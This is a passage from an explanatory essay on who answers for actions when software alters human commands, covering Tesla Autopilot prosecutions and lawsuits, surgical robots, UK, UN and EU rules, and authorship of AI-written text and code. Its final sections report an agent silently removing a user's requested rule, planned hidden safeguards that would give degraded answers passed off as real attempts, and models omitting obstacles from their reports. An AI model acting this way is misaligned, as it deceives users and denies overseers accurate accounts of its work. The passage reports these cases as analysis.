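The Kansas court's line between essential parts and optional devices has also become harder to draw. In most modern cars, the accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer, and a program works out how much power to supply. If a fault in that program turned a light press into full power, the driver would seem to have a defence, since nobody can drive the car without the program. If the fault were in the cruise-control program on the same computer, she might have no defence, because cruise control is optional.

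Little depended on the distinction in Baker's case, where the sentence was $10 and costs, but much more can depend on it when the charge is manslaughter. On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic at an intersection, killing both people in it. The Tesla was using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter, in what were apparently the first felony charges in the United States against someone using a partly automated driving system.

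At a preliminary hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case*, a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had switched Autopilot on about 20 minutes before the crash and had adjusted its set speed twice. His hands were on the wheel, so the car did not warn him about inattention. He neither braked nor steered. The prosecutor argued that doing nothing showed reckless disregard for others, while Riad's lawyer argued that driving at 74 mph on a city street would normally earn a ticket.

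Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him probation. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that the restitution decision came on the day Tesla announced a recall of more than two million cars to fix the system meant to check that drivers are paying attention. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning to other drivers. Because a plea leaves no appeal ruling for later courts to follow, the charges are only a warning.

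Riad gave no command in the last moments, so the prosecution could rely on his failure to brake. A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 raises the question of what counts as a command. A Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode, a more capable system that still requires supervision, ran off the end of a residential street and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he told police he had changed the music on the touchscreen and then "passed out". A Tesla vice president said the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator. The car's data support Tesla on that point. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by federal investigators at the NTSB, states that he pressed the pedal to 100 per cent and that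 the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Both accounts could be true, because an unconscious man's foot can press a pedal. If that happened, he did not press it voluntarily, and prosecutors would need to find fault in something he did earlier. New York's highest court allowed that approach in *People v. Decina* (1956), treating the driver's decision to drive as the relevant act. He knew he was prone to epileptic seizures, had one at the wheel and killed four children. The Texas driver denied having felt ill, so this argument may not fit him. The data record his command but can't show whether he meant to give it.

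### Negligence, defects and warnings

An injured person can sue the operator for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and can also sue the manufacturer over the product. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a badly welded joint, while a design defect makes every item built to that design unsafe. A failure to warn means the manufacturer didn't tell users about a danger it should have disclosed. Harmful corrections will usually involve a design defect or a failure to warn, because every car with the same software version has the same code.

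*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts apply to a product's design. The consumer-expectations test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. The risk-utility test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether omitting that design made the product unsafe.

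An operator expects the car to go where she steers it, even though she can't have expectations about a correction she has never heard of. Under the first test, a manufacturer's silence about a correction could therefore help the person suing.

Juries often divide fault by percentage. In some American states, a defendant who is partly at fault may have to pay the whole award and then try to recover the other parties' shares. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share.

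### Benavides v. Tesla

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, which suspended the limit, but Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

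The driver therefore controlled the speed while the car steered itself. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than a fifth of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot remained at least partly engaged. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake.

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, which at 62 miles per hour is a distance of about 46 metres.

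The case against McGee was strong. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He understood that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that reacting to a stop sign was his job. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking.

The case against Tesla was mostly about what it had allowed the driver, McGee, to do. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. In three months of owning the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. On his last drive, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly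 restrict his use of the feature. McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. According to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she reasoned in part that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, and that drivers might find it hard to learn the system's risks from a manual on a touchscreen. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla had sometimes succeeded in earlier cases by blaming the driver. In this case, however, the victims were bystanders who had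 never agreed to rely on the system.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee, who was not a defendant, and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla's share of that is about $42.6 million. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, added $200 million. Law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) puts the total against the company at $243 million.

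The percentages measure fault, not causal contribution. The crash would not have happened if McGee had looked up or, according to the plaintiffs, if Tesla had kept Autopilot off that road. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each failure would have a degree of responsibility of 1. The jury had to compare how badly McGee and Tesla had behaved, and no formula for causation makes that comparison.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

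The appeal depends largely on three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that these were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. It adds that nobody would expect a car to take back control from a driver who was steering and accelerating.

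The Chamber's point about custom is stronger for the braking than for the driver-facing camera or the restriction to mapped highways. General Motors had sold a Cadillac with both since 2017, which shows that they were feasible, though not that they were common. The Chamber also claims in its brief that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car. That goes beyond the facts both sides agreed on, since Autopilot was still steering. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes Tesla's narrower claim that he was "overriding the car's system" by pressing the accelerator.

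The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That objection is weak on its own, because a company can behave very badly and still bear the smaller share of the fault. The Chamber's argument that Tesla complied with the industry standards of the time is more serious. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based the cap on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

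### When the car overrides the driver

In false emergency braking, the car overrides the driver, the reverse of what happened in *Benavides*. For example, a driver may have her foot on the accelerator on a motorway when her car mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard, and the car behind runs into hers.

The driver would have a good answer to a criminal charge, because the car braked and she didn't. A prosecutor might cite *Baker* to argue that she had delegated braking to the machine. But UN rules for new cars require emergency braking to switch back on every time the car starts, so it is hard to say that she chose it the way Baker chose cruise control.

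In a civil case over a rear-end collision, suspicion may first fall on the driver behind, whom Florida law presumes negligent. He can rebut this presumption by showing that the car in front stopped abruptly where nobody would expect it. Suspicion then moves to the driver in front. She wasn't careless unless she had ignored a warning, such as the car braking for the same bridge the week before. The manufacturer comes into the case only when somebody establishes that the software applied the brakes.

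In November 2022, a Tesla on the San Francisco Bay Bridge changed lanes and slowed sharply, and eight vehicles collided behind and around it. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving had been on. The Star reported in 2023 that US regulators were investigating Autopilot for braking without driver input.

Proving that a machine took over can be difficult even when people in the car survive. In a 2023 California trial, passengers claimed that Autopilot had made a Tesla veer off a highway into a tree, killing the driver. Tesla replied that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had activated Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). The jury found for Tesla.

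Proving that false braking was a design defect is harder still, because any emergency brake makes some mistakes. In Tesla's defence, the Chamber argues that a system that braked for hazards outside the lane would have braked more often for phantom ones. Suppose a sensitive setting prevents 95 of every 100 crashes but causes 10 by braking falsely, while a cautious setting prevents 90 and causes 2. If all crashes are equally bad, the cautious setting is better, with 12 crashes against 15. Yet someone hurt in one of the five extra crashes that the cautious setting fails to prevent can cite the sensitive setting as a reasonable alternative. If the manufacturer chooses the sensitive setting, someone hurt by false braking can cite the cautious one. Because each jury sees only one kind of victim, juries applying the same risk-utility test could find either setting defective.

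### Surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers

Surgeons owe their patients reasonable care, which with a robot includes being adequately trained, using sensible settings and being ready to finish the operation another way. Courts have sometimes also held them liable for other people's mistakes. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an intern put too much silver nitrate into a newborn's eyes, and Pennsylvania's highest court held that a jury could find the obstetrician in charge liable. The court compared a surgeon in the operating theatre to the captain of a ship.

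Many American courts have since narrowed or rejected this "captain of the ship" doctrine, partly because nurses and anaesthetists have professional duties of their own and hospitals can pay for their employees' errors. Where it survives, it covers people under the surgeon's command, not software. A surgeon isn't automatically liable if her tremor filter distorts a cut, but she may be liable if she continues after the instrument starts to malfunction.

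Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of prescription drugs or medical devices may usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that patient. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court considered the limits of this doctrine in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*. Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot in 2008. It was his surgeon's first such operation without a supervising expert. Intuitive, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid obese patients, but Taylor was severely obese. The surgeon tore his rectum and had to finish with open surgery. Taylor suffered serious complications and died about four years later.

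Taylor's widow argued that Intuitive had given inadequate warnings; no one claimed that the robot had malfunctioned. A jury found for the company. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot. Warning the surgeon was not enough, since the hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot and how much training they needed first. The dissenting judges thought that warning the surgeon should satisfy Intuitive's duty.

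*Taylor* is relevant to silent correction, although the case involved none. The learned intermediary doctrine protects a manufacturer only if the doctor is actually informed. If a robot blocked or reshaped some of a surgeon's movements and the manual left this out, as Boeing's manual left out MCAS, the surgeon would know no more about it than her patient, and the manufacturer could not rely on having warned her. After *Taylor*, the manufacturer would also have to tell the hospital, at least in Washington.

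A patient can lose a lawsuit for lack of proof even when the surgeon saw the robot fail. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation in Pennsylvania. Neither the surgical team nor a company representative could get it working, so the surgeon switched to conventional keyhole instruments. The patient, Roland Mracek, later had heavy bleeding, as well as lasting erectile dysfunction and groin pain. He sued Intuitive but lost because he had no expert witness on the robot.

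The federal court ruled for the company without a trial. A jury couldn't tell from the error messages alone whether the robot was defective, and Mracek had no evidence connecting its failure to his injuries. Pennsylvania law sometimes lets a plaintiff infer a defect from a malfunction, but he has to rule out other reasonable causes, and Mracek hadn't. An appeals court agreed in 2010.

Mracek knew that the machine had failed, but a patient injured by a cut that the software distorted would first have to discover that the instrument hadn't followed the surgeon's hand. The surgeon may not have noticed, and the manufacturer may hold the only detailed record. The patient would still need an expert to explain why the software's change was a defect rather than an acceptable compromise between removing tremor and following the surgeon's movements.

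How the device reached the market also affects the claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that went through the full approval process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The da Vinci reached the market by a quicker route for devices substantially equivalent to earlier ones, and that route generally leaves such claims open.

### Injury reports involving AI-assisted devices

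Reports to the FDA give some idea of how often surgical robots do something the surgeon didn't ask for. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues studied 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. About 8.6 per cent of the reports, or roughly 900, described instruments operating unintentionally. Many others concerned broken parts or electrical faults. A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm.

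More recent concern is about AI that informs the surgeon but does not move the instruments. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows the surgeon where the instruments are inside the patient's head. The FDA had received fewer than ten reports of malfunctions or injuries before TruDi's manufacturer added AI in 2021, and it has received at least 100 since, including at least ten injuries. Several reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

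The rise is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that the AI made the system more dangerous. More surgeons may have been using the system, or more of them may have been filing reports. The FDA warns that such reports may be incomplete or wrong and can't be used to calculate how often a device fails.

If the allegations are true, the software did not alter the surgeons' commands. The surgeons moved the instruments as they intended, but relied on false information about where the instruments were. Courts will probably treat this as a familiar dispute about whether the surgeon should have relied on the screen. The surgeon could be harder to defend here than if the software had distorted her movements, because she could have checked the display against the anatomy in front of her.

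The FDA considers the surgeon to be in control, saying that robotically assisted devices are not really robots because they can't operate without direct human control. That is accurate about who starts and guides an operation, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a movement that the software has altered. For devices that use AI, the agency can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for future software changes, including the tests each change must pass. A company could therefore retrain a program that interprets a surgeon's movements without filing a new application, as long as the change stayed within the plan. The surgeon's knowledge of the change would then depend largely on how well the company explained it.

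### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Legislators can assign responsibility in advance instead of leaving courts to work it out after a crash. Britain has gone furthest in doing this for the person in the driving seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. While the self-driving feature is engaged, the person at the controls is a "user-in-charge", who can't be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts.

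If the car asks her to take over, it must give her time to do so, and she loses the immunity when that time runs out. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car drives. It can face fines or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

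An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. When a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective.

These rules don't help when software alters a driver's command. A driver whose lane-keeper resists her swerve around a ladder is still driving, so she has no immunity. If the ladder then hits a cyclist, he has to show that she drove carelessly or that the lane-keeper was defective. If the car had been driving itself, its insurer would have to pay without such proof. The Act also provides little guidance on moments when the person and the software are both in control. It defines the user-in-charge as someone who could control the car but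 isn't doing so. If a startled user-in-charge jerks the wheel and the software passes on half of the movement, a court would have to decide whether she was controlling the car.

### UN rules on driver assistance

United Nations vehicle regulations address altered commands more directly. They set technical conditions that a car must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the countries that apply them, including Britain, Japan and the EU members but not the United States. They don't determine who pays after a crash.

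Regulation 79, on steering, covers systems that briefly correct a driver who is leaving her lane. The car must show a visual warning for at least a second when it makes a correction, and sound an alarm if the correction goes on for long. The driver must be able to overpower it with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a 5-kilogram bag. The Lion Air first officer was pulling against nearly nine times that force. The warning and the override might still not save the driver at the ladder in the time she had.

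Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems such as Autopilot that steer and control speed continuously under the driver's supervision. The driver remains responsible, but the car must monitor the driver's attention and give increasingly insistent warnings if it lapses. The manufacturer's advertising must not imply that the system can do more than it can. If Florida had applied a similar rule in 2019, the plaintiffs in *Benavides* could have cited a legal standard on monitoring instead of arguing about industry custom.

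Regulation 157 permits a car that is driving itself in its lane to weaken or suppress the driver's input if that input is about to cause a collision, as the guard did when the startled driver jerked the wheel. The driver's override is therefore stronger while she is responsible for the driving than when the car has taken over, which sensibly matches power to responsibility. The car must record such suppressions, so she could later show what she had tried to do.

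### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older cars and robots stay under the 1985 rules, which will therefore still govern many accidents for years. Both sets of rules let an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, provided the product was defective and caused the damage. Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or as a download. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

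It therefore matters little whether the software altered a command or replaced it. A court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and misuse, its instructions and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. A correction could make the product fail this test even if the operator gave the original command and could have overridden the change.

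The directive also addresses some of the problems of proof that defeated Mracek. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include records of the operator's commands. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A lane-keeper that took 80 newtons to overpower could therefore be presumed defective, because the UN limit is 50. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

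Mracek might still have lost. A robot that stops working during an operation has plainly malfunctioned, so a court might presume a defect. But it would presume that the defect caused his injuries only if they were typical of that defect, and bleeding a week after a conventional operation is not an obvious result of the robot shutting down. He would therefore have needed evidence that the switch to conventional surgery had harmed him.

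The European directive treats shared fault differently from Florida law. A manufacturer whose defective product contributed to an injury still owes the victim full compensation when a third party was also careless. If a European court heard a case like *Benavides* and found a defect, the victims could claim all of their compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. On the Florida figures, the manufacturer would owe $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, but the directive provides no punitive damages. If the driver were the injured person, the court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the driver's own carelessness.

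## Authorship of text and code completed by AI

Investigators can compare a car's path with the one its driver was steering for, but they often can't compare a sentence completed by software with the one its writer intended, because people start sentences without knowing how they will end. A phone that fixes a misspelling restores the word its owner had in mind, but an assistant that writes the second half of a sentence may be supplying words the writer hadn't thought of yet, in which case it isn't correcting anything.

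### Intentions without words

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) examines an extreme form of this problem, brain implants that speak for people who can't. The user vividly imagines saying something, electrodes record activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat, and a program works out the sounds. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another, and uses this to fill in words where the signal is unclear and replace improbable ones. Some of what the user "says" therefore comes from the statistics of the language.

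Maslen and Rainey call such a device technically accurate if each stage faithfully represents the one before, from brain signal to sound. It is semantically accurate if it produces what the user wanted to say. Semantic accuracy is hard to establish because speakers often have "hazy" intentions. A woman may know that she wants to disagree but choose the words only as she speaks, so she has no finished sentence to check the output against. When Nicholas Card and colleagues tested a speech implant in 2024, they could measure its accuracy, about 97 per cent of words, because the user was trying to say sentences shown on a screen. For open conversation, they had to ask him whether the device had got it right.

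Users of a robot arm or a brain-controlled wheelchair usually have clearer goals than users of a speech implant. Someone who wants to cross a room may not care which way the wheelchair goes around the table, so she can pick the destination and leave the steering to the software. In speech, the wording itself often matters. Maslen and Rainey therefore want speech implants to let users guide the words as they form, even if that makes speech somewhat slower. The difference is a matter of degree, since a person ordering coffee cares little about phrasing, and a dancer with a robotic arm would care a great deal about the arm's path.

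Predictive text on a phone gives the writer more protection than a speech implant would. She can see and reject each word before she sends the message, whereas an implant user hears her words at the same moment as everyone else. Maslen and Rainey recommend letting the implant user stop the speech partway, though by then her listeners may have heard enough to understand it.

### Owning the words and answering for them

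An implant might voice a user's passing thought word for word, although she doesn't believe it and never meant to say it. It might also produce a better sentence than the one she was trying to form. Accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether the words are hers. On Maslen and Rainey's account, she owns the content if she would endorse it after critical reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. She could endorse it because it fits her lasting values, desires and beliefs, or for other reasons she could give. A phrase that the device learned from her past speech can be hers even if she contributed very little this time.

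Responsibility for producing the sentence depends instead on her control and on what she could foresee. Suppose she knows that her implant sometimes turns mild words into insults, and she uses it in a tense meeting anyway. If it insults a colleague, she may be to blame for letting that happen, but not for contempt towards the colleague, which she doesn't feel.

Endorsement seems a more useful test of authorship when the person's intention is vague than it did for robot arms, where an operator can approve of a movement she didn't intend. When a writer or programmer has only a rough idea of what she wants, many completions could fit it, and her reaction is one of the few ways to find out whether a particular completion does.

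However, the device may influence the user's reaction to the words as well as the words themselves. As Maslen and Rainey acknowledge, people sometimes discover what they think by hearing themselves say it. If the device chose the words, the user may take them as evidence that she holds an opinion she didn't have before.

### Suggestions that change opinions

Ordinary autocomplete can have this effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which they could accept word by word. Before sending a participant's text to the model, the software added a hidden instruction to argue for one side. It added another such instruction just before the participant's latest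 sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow the writer's own view.

People writing with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

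Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. The assistant most influenced people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the effect was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent called the suggestions unbalanced when they supported the participant's own view, and 30 per cent when they opposed it.

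The survey came minutes after the writing, so the shift may not have lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the assistant more one-sided than most commercial products. In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found similar shifts on issues such as the death penalty. Suggestions in the text moved opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

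That last result complicates Maslen and Rainey's test. Someone whose opinion has shifted can endorse her post, give reasons for it and know that the software was biased, so by their test she owns the content. This is reasonable if a suggestion gave her an argument that she weighed, as she might weigh a friend's, but less so if she would have agreed just as readily with an assistant that argued the opposite. Participants were somewhat selective, accepting fewer suggestions that went against their likely views, but an individual writer has no opposing assistant with which to check her own response. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, warns that writers who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own and may be unable to tell whether they are.

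### Signatures, credit and blame

The typists in Logan and Crump's experiments took credit for words that the computer had fixed. In contrast, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found in two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, that people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had written for them. However, they also refrained from publicly declaring the AI to be its author. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Training the AI to imitate their style did not change the effect.

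This needn't be dishonest. A signature on a postcard or a speech often means "I stand by this" rather than "I chose these words", and few people expect a president to have written every line of an address. Signing becomes misleading when readers take the signature as evidence of skill, as with a student essay. Participants treated human ghostwriters much as they treated AI, though their private and public answers differed even more when they thought a person had done the writing.

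Someone who signs work completed by AI may get more blame than credit for it. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI creates a credit–blame asymmetry. Someone who produces a good text with little skill or effort deserves less credit for it, but someone who publishes a harmful text without checking it deserves as much blame as ever. This is because people usually get credit for achieving something, but can be blamed just for being careless.

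Earp and colleagues then surveyed about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text if the model had learned from the user's own earlier writing, but this mostly didn't change how much they blamed the user for a harmful one. Observers therefore seem to share Maslen and Rainey's view that having written the earlier texts counts toward owning the new one, although people in the ghostwriter studies didn't feel this about their own texts. British participants also blamed people more for a harmful text written with any AI than for one written without it, perhaps because using AI looked careless.

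### Copyright and control over expression

A freelance ghostwriter normally owns the copyright in the text and can sign it over to the client. Under American law, an AI system has no copyright to sign over, so nobody owns text that it writes without enough human control.

The US Copyright Office explained how much control a person needs to be considered an author in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025. Copyright protects a particular expression, such as the words of a story, but not the idea itself. The Office concluded that with current technology a prompt alone conveys only ideas, because the system determines how to express them. One of its examples was a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, and the picture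 included a human hand that the user hadn't requested. In the Office's view, revising the prompt many times doesn't make the user an author, because it produces more pictures to choose from without giving the user more control over how the system makes them.

People can still own words or drawings of theirs that remain visible in the output, as well as their creative arrangement of AI material and their changes to it. Most of the posts in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment would presumably qualify, since their writers composed most of the sentences. The one participant in ten who took more than three quarters of a post from the model would have a weaker claim.

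Two lawsuits have tested the requirement of a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with his software as the sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The appeals court didn't decide how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human was the author.

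*Allen v. Perlmutter* does raise that question. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. He says he used at least 624 prompts. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. In court, Allen compared the software to a camera. The Office replied in its brief that he had picked his favourite from an array of machine-made images and then modestly revised it (US Copyright Office, 2026). Law360 listed no ruling in the case as of June 2026.

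The comparison with a camera supports Allen in one respect, because photographers also own pictures full of details they never chose. But a photographer who moves the camera slightly to the left can predict how the picture will change, while someone who changes one word of a prompt may not be able to. Allen's case would be stronger for tools that let a user change only a selected part of an image, and the Office's report allows for such claims.

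The Office's standard is almost the reverse of Maslen and Rainey's. A writer who wholeheartedly endorses an AI's paragraph may own its content in their sense but have no copyright in it. The difference makes sense because Maslen and Rainey want to know whether a text represents a person, while copyright law determines whether that person may stop others from copying it.

### From accepted suggestions to coding agents

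Within a few years, programmers went from having AI complete lines of code to giving it whole tasks. In 2023, GitHub reported that its autocomplete tool Copilot wrote an average of 46 per cent of its users' code. These programmers saw each suggestion before it entered the file. An agent instead takes an instruction such as "let customers cancel an order", reads the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and returns a finished change. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that its model Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's new code. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports the same figure from the amended filing.

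That figure counts code, and an engineer can make every important decision about a program without typing any of it. She can also leave decisions open without noticing. Suppose the instruction about cancelled orders leaves 20 choices to the agent, from refund deadlines to the wording of an email, and she has a 95 per cent chance of approving of each one. If the choices are independent, she has about a 36 per cent chance of approving of all 20. Reading the finished change carefully would reveal many of the choices she would reject, but would take some of the time the agent saved.

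Open-source projects have had to decide whose name goes on code that AI helped write. In 2025 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, revealed that a language model had written all of a patch accepted into the kernel under his name. A colleague who had reviewed the patch hadn't known. The kernel's documentation now has rules for AI assistants. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line certifying the right to submit the code, and only a human may add it. That person must review the AI's code, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and the model version.

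The two lines separately record who answers for the code and what helped write it. They don't show which parts of the code the AI wrote or how closely the human read them. Some other projects considered it unsafe for contributors to sign for AI-generated code. QEMU, which makes software for simulating computers, began refusing such code in 2025 because contributors couldn't be sure of its origin and legal status.

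Huiberts's *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* describes a case that supports this worry. A developer used Claude to build a solver for a class of optimisation problems and advertised it as "written from scratch". A specialist who works for the maker of a rival solver pointed out that parts came from two existing programs, and Claude's comments in the code showed that it had used them as a direct reference. Whatever the developer knew at the time, someone who hasn't read the code can't honestly vouch for where it came from.

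### Changes that agents don't report

An agent can also depart from its instructions. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that several users of Claude complained in November 2026 that it was sabotaging their work. One of them, Jake Kozloski, runs a dating service and wanted filters based on race and estimated IQ. By his account, the agent agreed to add a racial preference rule but later removed it without telling him.

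Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything. Its spokesperson said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which the model sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Many readers will be glad that the filter failed, but an open refusal would have prevented the filtering just as well, and Kozloski would have known what his product did. A company that believes it has installed a rule may also promise its customers things that its software doesn't do.

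The complaints drew on an earlier dispute about changes Anthropic had designed. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its model Fable 5 that safeguards against certain uses, including some AI research, "will not be visible to the user". The system might rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or use a slightly retrained version of the model. In each case, the user would get a less effective answer that looked like an honest attempt. After researchers reacted angrily, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In November, its spokesperson said the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, although it had limited some of a newer model's research skills during training.

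Pearl suggests that intent separates overcaution from sabotage. Intent matters for blaming Anthropic, and for the argument that a machine can act as its designers' proxy, since somebody planned the June safeguards and apparently nobody planned the dating agent's rule. It matters less for the user's authorship, because in both cases the result carried out something other than what she intended, and she would have put her name to it without knowing. A less skilled model is different, because it can still carry out her request as well as its skills allow.

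Agents can mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

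Programmers can track code changes unusually well because version-control software shows every line that an agent added or removed, but it doesn't reveal omissions of this kind. If an agent has to combine sales figures from five files and can find only four, the record of changes will show the finished report but not that a file was missing. The agent needs to tell the programmer.

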